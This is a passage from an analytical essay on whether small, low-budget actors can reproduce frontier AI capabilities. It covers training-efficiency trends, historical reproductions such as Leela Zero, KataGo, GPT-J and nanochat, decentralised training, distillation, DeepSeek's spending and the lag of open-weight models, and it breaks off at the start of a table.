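A small actor can get these savings by following published recipes, but only once, and its competitors have them too. The transformer's steeper scaling curve also makes a lack of compute a bigger disadvantage. Multiplying compute by 5,000, roughly the increase from 10^23 FLOP to Grok 4's training run, would cut an LSTM's avoidable loss by about 43% and a transformer's by about 55%.

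A future invention of the same kind would favour large runs even more clearly. Suppose a new design matched the transformer at 10^21 FLOP and improved on its slope by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's. It would cut the compute needed by about 6× at 10^23 FLOP and 160× at 5 × 10^26. Latecomers would still benefit when matching an old model, because the saving depends on the capability they are aiming for. By the same fitted curves, a transformer would need about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10^23, which lowers the price from $100,000 to about $150.

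Between such inventions, the cost of matching an existing transformer falls only through better data and smaller refinements. Someone training at this scale can use both, and the evidence suggests that small runs benefit from them at least as much as large ones. But the public text collections are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better filtering must eventually run out. Data written by experts costs money, and synthetic data usually requires access to a stronger model.

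Reinforcement learning probably helps large models more too, because they succeed at more tasks to begin with. Forethought notes that small models seem to stop improving much earlier. No one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, but a model trained from scratch with 10^21 FLOP may be too weak to benefit much.

For pre-training from scratch with public methods and data, an efficiency gain of 1.3× to 1.6× a year is therefore a more realistic expectation than the 10× annual fall in the compute needed to match recent models on benchmarks. At 1.57× a year, the joint rate in Patel's experiment, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would take about 16 years to fall to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the 3.2 years calculated earlier. That rate comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and excludes post-training, so a small actor could have a much shorter wait, particularly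 if it can learn from existing models.

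## How well have small teams reproduced frontier results from scratch?

Small teams have matched leading results many times, but mostly in narrow fields or several years late. A model counts as a reproduction from scratch only if its developer starts with random parameters. That rules out INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, two of the best-known models from Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models across many owners' computers. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on Alibaba's QwQ-32B and made INTELLECT-3 by fine-tuning, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The company's INTELLECT-1 did start from random parameters.

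### Board games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes that an earlier version had needed hundreds of thousands of games by strong human players, which outsiders could not easily get. AlphaGo Zero removed that obstacle, and about a week later the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open version of the same method. That December DeepMind extended the method to chess with AlphaZero, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate games. A month later, Gary Linscott and other volunteers released Leela Chess Zero.

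The volunteers could share the work because most of the computation goes into playing games. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that each position takes hundreds of runs of the network. A volunteer's computer can download the current network, play games and send back the moves. A central server then trains the network on everyone's games, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes. The volunteers' machines never need to exchange data with each other.

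DeepMind had reported training AlphaZero for nine hours on chess, while Leela Chess Zero took several months to reach grandmaster level. Leela first beat a human grandmaster in April 2018. In February 2019 it lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by 50.5 to 49.5. Researchers believe Leela's later networks are stronger than AlphaZero's, but DeepMind never released AlphaZero for a direct match.

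KataGo is the best example of a small team saving compute by improving the method. Its author, David Wu, worked at Jane Street, which supplied the computers. He compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, which had trained on thousands of graphics cards for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 cards, a fiftyfold saving in compute. At $2 per card-hour, the run would cost at most about $27,000.

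Part of the saving came from giving the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero's network learned to predict the winner and the best next move. KataGo's also predicted the opponent's reply and which player would own each of the board's 361 points. Some of Wu's other changes relied on knowledge of Go, and even the general ones may not work elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide compute between finishing games and searching positions can be different for chess than for Go.

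KataGo's developers also kept adding compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, at least 26 times as much as the 19-day run.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, won a scientific competition in late 2020. DeepMind initially described the design only in outline. A team at the University of Washington used that outline to build RoseTTAFold in about seven months.

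RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its developers trained it for four weeks on 64 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 needed, although AlphaFold 2 probably had the more efficient design.

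DeepMind published the full method and code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. OpenFold, a project led from Columbia University, retrained the system from scratch and reached roughly the same accuracy in 2022. The earlier accuracy gap of ten percentage points was due more to unpublished details than to a lack of money.

### Language models from 2019 to 2022

The first reproductions of large language models came quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had trained their own version, with similar results, using about $50,000 of free computing from Google.

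GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, was much harder to match because OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train it. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, formed that year to reproduce it. In June 2021 the group released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and did about as well as a smaller version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Google donated the chips used for training. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, trained on 96 data-centre chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. It was better than GPT-J but fell short of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

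BLOOM reached GPT-3's full size in July 2022. More than a thousand researchers contributed, and the French state provided 384 chips on a public supercomputer for three and a half months. BLOOM scored about the same as the original GPT-3 on one broad set of English tests. By then OpenAI was selling improved versions of GPT-3, and Google had trained PaLM with about six times BLOOM's compute.

### GPT-2 for $73

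OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, which would have cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that he could beat GPT-2's score with nanochat, his open-source program for training a chatbot, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73. Karpathy concluded that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison 2026).

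GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and nanochat scored 0.2585 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two models could still differ in abilities that CORE doesn't test.

Much of the progress came shortly after nanochat's release. Willison (2025) reported that the October 2025 version took 12 hours at $24 an hour, or $288, to slightly outperform GPT-2. A copy of the project's leaderboard on GitLink lists a time of 2.02 hours by March 2026, which would cost about $48. The last record cut the time by more than a quarter and came with a switch to another public dataset. The project was partly catching up with known methods, so its sixfold improvement in five months doesn't mean that the field was advancing at that rate.

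In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that this saving breaks down into 6× from chips, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. The chip factor looks about right. A TPU v3 device had a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second and cost $8 an hour. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and the ones used for nanochat cost $3 an hour each, so a dollar bought 6.3 times as many operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work, gives 11×, but it uses a peak speed twice as high, which an H100 reaches only with lower-precision or specially arranged numbers.

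The data factor is less certain. In 2024 Karpathy made an earlier copy of GPT-2 for $672. It matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens. OpenAI may have used about 100 billion, counting repeats of the same text. The same follow-up attributes much of the difference to those repeats, with a guess that better text alone saved only 2× to 4×. Byrnes's 8× therefore probably combines better text with better use of it.

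A small actor could already afford to train GPT-2 in 2019. If Grok 4's estimated training cost of $500 million also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take almost seven years to reach $1 million.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In May 2026, three Yale students brought it down to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs 36 cents.

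Most of the speedup came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. One idea from the contest was Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted.

The price of the final run leaves out the cost of finding the recipe. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. If every 1% had cost that much, the 31-fold speedup would have taken about $860,000 of labour, though the early gains were surely cheaper. The search can also use a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 chip-hours, in a related contest that allows changes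 mainly to the optimizer. They lowered the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

It isn't clear how many of these gains would carry over to larger scales. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some won't, and the measured gains are slightly larger for smaller models. The follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work estimates that algorithms for GPT-2-sized models improved by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the rate in Patel's experiment.

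### Training across many owners' machines

Small actors could pool their computers if none of them can afford a large training run alone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this pooling from large companies spreading a run across several data centres, which depends on similar techniques.

Training a language model this way is harder than sharing out chess games. In the simplest arrangement, each participant keeps a copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The participants then average their changes before processing more text. In a data centre, this exchange takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

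DiLoCo, a method from DeepMind, lets each participant make up to 500 updates to its own copy of the model before the copies are compared and averaged. Participants can also round the numbers they send and transmit only the largest changes. Training is less efficient this way because copies that train separately drift apart. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

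INTELLECT-1 is a 10-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 approved participants contributed as many as 112 H100s. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found that the model scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% scored by Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B from 2023.

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run and earn rewards through a blockchain. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6%, but scored 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower than LLaMA-2-70B on five of the seven tests. The comparison is loose because Covenant-72B had newer data, including a final stage with text chosen for instructions, mathematics and code. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia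 data-centre chips that few hobbyists can afford.

A single consumer graphics card can't hold a large model, so in *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven groups of layers and gave each participant one group. Text passes through a chain of participants, and corrections pass back along it. The researchers compressed these signals about a hundredfold, which made the method practical on ordinary internet connections.

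Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly using consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s in one place, and its loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. But the run needed only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost around $26,000 at the price used earlier.

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

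Epoch AI doubts that enough people will contribute computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what training GPT-4 took. A network with as much hardware investment as Bitcoin's could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin attracts that investment because miners earn money.

### How the delay grew with cost

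The projects in this table all started from random parameters. The delays run from the target's announcement and are approximate.

| Project | Target | Delay | People and compute | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | AlphaGo Zero | Code within a week, strong play much later | Volunteers' computers | Volunteers | Very strong, but no direct match |
| Leela Chess Zero | AlphaZero at chess | About a year | Volunteers' computers | Volunteers | Later networks probably stronger |
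| KataGo | ELF OpenGo | About a year | One main author, under 30 cards for 19 days | Jane Street | Stronger |
| Brown graduates' GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 6 months | Two people, $50,000 of computing | Google | Similar |
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 | 7 months | University team, 64 cards for 4 weeks | Research funders | 80.3% against 90.2% |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold 2 | About 18 months | University-led group | Research funders and partners | About equal |
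| GPT-J | 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 | 13 months | A few volunteers, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Google | About equal |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Full GPT-3 | 21 months | Volunteers, 96 chips | CoreWeave | Below target |
| BLOOM | Full GPT-3 | 26 months | Over 1,000 people, 384 chips for 3.5 months | French state | Roughly level in English |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of a small GPT-2-style model | Over 5 years after GPT-2 | 36 contributors by March 2026, 8 chips | Contributors and sponsors | Matched in 81 seconds |
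| nanochat | GPT-2 | 7 years | Karpathy and contributors, 8 chips for 3 hours | $73 per run | Matched on CORE |
| INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B, as a comparison | 16 months | Up to 112 chips | Participants | Below it on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B, as a comparison | 32 months | Owners of servers with 8 or more chips | Participants, for rewards | About level |

When a result originally cost tens of thousands of dollars, small teams usually came close to matching it within about a year. Nanochat and the speedrun took longer only because they aimed to reproduce an old result more cheaply. Matching GPT-3 at full size took more than two years and a national supercomputer. None of these projects has matched GPT-4 from scratch, three and a half years after its release.

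That record is hard to reconcile with a 10× annual fall in the compute needed. At that rate, GPT-4's capability would now take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or $5,000. At the 1.57× a year in Patel's experiment, it would still take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or $4 million, which fits the record better. But small teams have much less reason to try, since they can download an open-weight model for free. Others use stronger models to help train their own. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers used distillation, according to Epoch AI.

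Small teams did best where data was free and success was easy to measure. A Go program generates its own games, and RoseTTAFold could learn from a public archive of protein structures. Training either kind of system also took far less compute than training a large language model. The imitators learned what to build from DeepMind's papers, which saved them most of the failed experiments. A small actor trying to reproduce a current frontier model would lack both the developer's recipe and the expert data it paid for.

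The published record probably makes small teams look more successful than they are. Teams that run out of money rarely publish a paper, and nobody has counted the attempts. EleutherAI never trained the full-sized GPT-3 it set out to reproduce, but people remember GPT-J as a success. Lidin and colleagues also tested a 40-billion-parameter model from Psyche Consilience, another project that trains models over the internet. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

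### Has a small team ever been first?

None of the teams in the table reached its target capability before a large developer did, but some later took the lead in their fields. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program by 2022, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes Leela Chess Zero as the strongest neural-network chess engine. DeepMind had stopped competing by then, so this is poor evidence that a small team could overtake a company that was still spending heavily.

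Small teams have been first to find some new methods. Wu found a fiftyfold saving that Facebook's researchers had missed, and speedrun contestants invented Muon, which companies later used in models thousands of times larger. In both cases, experiments were cheap enough for outsiders to run many of them.

AlexNet is the clearest case of a small team reaching a frontier capability first. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition network in about six days on two gaming graphics cards, which cost roughly $1,000 in total. It won that year's leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

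## Can developers with little compute keep up by copying the leaders?

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete at the frontier. Such a developer could try to save compute by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, reproducing their ideas, or training on the outputs of their models. These routes narrow its gap with the leaders only if they help it more than they help the leaders, because gains that both share leave the gap unchanged.

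A tenth of the leaders' compute is still far more than a small actor has. Epoch AI's examples include MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A $1 million budget buys about 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. A method that can't make up for a tenfold gap therefore won't bring a small actor to the frontier, though it may still make older capabilities much cheaper to reach.

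### Inventing and reproducing methods

A shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to look for savings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for getting good results from modest training runs, devised a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program gives answer i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to predict rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that GRPO, with 16 answers per question, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

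But OpenAI had built the first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI and Google also developed modern transformer language models and the study of how they scale. Epoch AI thinks the richest companies are more likely to find the next big improvement, because they can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

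Some evidence suggests that developers with little compute can still invent useful methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the improvements that took significant resources, the amount needed doubled each year. Yet Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many good ideas still take little compute to find. Small teams can therefore expect to keep producing inventions like Muon, but they will rarely keep an advantage, since the leaders can adopt anything they publish.

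Developers can often reproduce other people's ideas quickly. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks. But a company that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leaders keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

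Ideas and researchers also move from poorer developers to richer ones. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, which seems right for a race to the frontier. But a small actor that is content to arrive late still saves money by copying.

### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The looser form common today needs only the teacher's written answers, which anyone can buy if the teacher's owner sells access.

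DeepSeek tested this with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning. For the reasoning examples, it sampled several answers to each question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept the correct ones. It then used the full set to fine-tune (train further) existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek's paper describes training on sampled text, although Epoch AI describes the experiment as distillation from full probabilities (those the model assigns to every possible next token). An outsider with enough of R1's answers could therefore have done the same.

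The table gives the results for the Qwen students, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion active per token, 671 billion in total | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
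| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a third on AIME and a quarter on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It scored higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but lower in science and programming. Size isn't the only reason for this pattern, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

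Copying R1 was also cheap. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them for three passes would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $2,500 at the price used earlier. DeepSeek spent about another $10,000 on chip time to create the examples.

For someone who can afford only a small model, copying a strong teacher works much better than repeating the teacher's training. The distilled Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model trained directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps scored only 47.0%. In early experiments, DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning hardly improved AIME scores for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, although a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics did improve later.

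Distillation's compute savings across a wide range of tasks are harder to estimate. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models and found that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses that the saving for broad ability is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. OpenAI's "mini" models support this estimate. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI also expects that developers will still need their own reinforcement learning for good reasoning across many kinds of task.

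Of the three routes, distillation helps poorer developers the most relative to richer ones, but it can't take them past the frontier by itself, because the model being copied has to exist first. The leaders can also delay copying by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that kept up with little money. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours for training V3 on Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $5.576 million. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that turning V3's base model into R1 cost another $294,000 at the same rent. The two steps together cost about $5.9 million, slightly more than a small actor could pay.

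But that sum covers only the successful runs. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. A year's rent for the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be $36 million, before salaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date. DeepSeek hasn't published its total spending, but on that estimate the hardware cost at least 85 times as much as the successful runs.

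Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The R1 estimate is solid, because DeepSeek published the number of parameters and tokens, which give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone. Epoch AI calls its o1 estimate a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI's compute estimate is also speculative, and used little compute for the later training. Training o1 could easily have taken three or thirty times as much compute as training R1, instead of ten.

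Even a tenfold ratio wouldn't mean that DeepSeek's methods were ten times better than OpenAI's at the time. Most of the compute went into the base models, and DeepSeek's V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, seven months would account for a factor of about four.

R1 also matched o1 in some subjects but not in others. It scored slightly higher on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and lower on GPQA (71.5% to 75.7%). On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%.

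It is unclear how much DeepSeek relied on other companies' models. Its researchers say they pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If MiniMax collected 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, as Epoch AI estimates from the accusation, it had about 100 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

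### Reasoning models for less than $1,000

Several university teams have made capable models for the price of a laptop by taking another developer's model and fine-tuning it on a different model's outputs. In March 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost under $500 and the training under $100. Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in the team's own small comparison, but it often stated false things confidently.

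Sky-T1, from a group at Berkeley, followed in January 2025. For under $450, the group fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 examples, mostly taken from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. Sky-T1 was about as good at mathematics as o1-preview, the first version of o1, but well behind it on graduate-level science.

A few weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1 by training the same Qwen model on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The final run took about seven H100-hours, or $14. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because the researchers made the model continue when it would have stopped early. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no real improvement over the 1,000. This suggests that Qwen could already do most of the mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to work through problems at length.

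The $14 is therefore only a small part of the cost of creating such a model. Alibaba pre-trained its 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or $3.5 million at the price used earlier. That is 250,000 times the cost of the s1 run, not counting Google's spending on Gemini.

Doing the whole job costs about as much as this calculation suggests. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI at $2.75 million, even though the developers were applying a recipe they had already worked out. In one stage of fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That comparison used about $74,000 of chip time, enough to pay for s1's final run 5,000 times.

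### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities without any training, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a better guide than the cost of training to what small actors can use. Epoch AI measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found that the lag had averaged three months since the start of 2023.

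The four-month figure uses a generous test. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark data. If its central score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies sometimes keep their best closed models unreleased, so the true lag may be longer.

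How far DeepSeek appears to trail the leading American models depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

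Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised doubts about these estimates in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June, in a public comparison of text answers. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later tests that found lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capability. Six to eight months is probably a better estimate of the general lag than four, although K3 and its successors may lag less on everyday work.

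*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips would cost $70 an hour. A small company could afford that for a specific job, but a hobbyist would need a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

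### Depending on what others release

The developers of the best open-weight models are large companies, even when their final training runs look cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million at the price used earlier. K2.5 scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index than Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute. A small actor could nearly afford the same run, but it would also need Moonshot's research, data and staff. Downloading K2.5 and fine-tuning it is far easier.

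That option exists only because Moonshot chose to publish the weights, and companies often change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, while planning to offer open versions later. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu, by contrast, began releasing weights, citing DeepSeek's success. Political pressure may also affect whether weights are released. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the heads of American AI companies lobby against open-weight models because they see them as a serious competitive threat.

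If open-weight releases stopped, small actors would still have the models they had downloaded, because nobody can recall those weights. They could keep fine-tuning those models and training them on whatever outputs the closed companies sell. To improve the underlying model any further, they would have to do their own pre-training, which small actors have so far been unable to afford for anything near the frontier.

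## Do efficiency gains close the gap to the largest developers?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, rich or poor, can get higher performance each year for the same money.

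GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. OpenAI could also benefit from cheaper training, and it spent more on GPT-4, reportedly up to $100 million.

### Who stays ahead when everyone gets the same savings

Pilz and his coauthors describe this with two functions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into b = f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p = f_a(b). Together they give

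p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Chips and algorithms both improve, so f_c(i) rises over time for every i. Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less (the access effect), and a given amount of money buys more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each spend a constant amount, and a useful capability requires a certain level of performance. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches that level first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company is well past it. The individual never overtakes either company, because performance increases with spending.

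The example also assumes that all three have equal access to improvements and use only models they trained themselves. In practice, large developers have raised their spending much faster than others, they keep many of their methods secret, and some design their own chips, all of which widens the gap. The release of model weights narrows it.

The model ranks developers but doesn't measure the gaps between them, and the value of a lead depends on the market. In zero-sum competition, a competitor with a tiny advantage can take most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster firm can exploit price differences before its rivals do. Leaders can also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building an AI model into software that people already use. But where performance has a ceiling, latecomers can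 catch up. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no improvement on that task.

### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap will shrink even if the largest developers keep increasing their spending. The "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget. Hans Gundlach also led the study, described earlier, of older training methods.

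Their argument relies on diminishing returns. Because loss falls as a power of effective compute, each further tenfold increase removes less of it than the one before. If both developers start with effective compute C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is

ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^−α

Here g_a is the yearly gain from algorithms and g_h the yearly gain from hardware, which both developers share. The leader's spending grows by a further factor of g_i. The paper uses g_a = 2.8, g_h = 1.4, g_i ≈ 3.6 and α = 0.155.

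This example uses round numbers and assumes that each year shared progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by 4, while the leader's spending multiplies its own by a further 3. It sets α at 0.154. Both developers start with a reducible loss, the part a better model could remove, of 1. The last column shows how many years earlier the leader had the small developer's current effective compute.

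| Year | Leader's compute advantage | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
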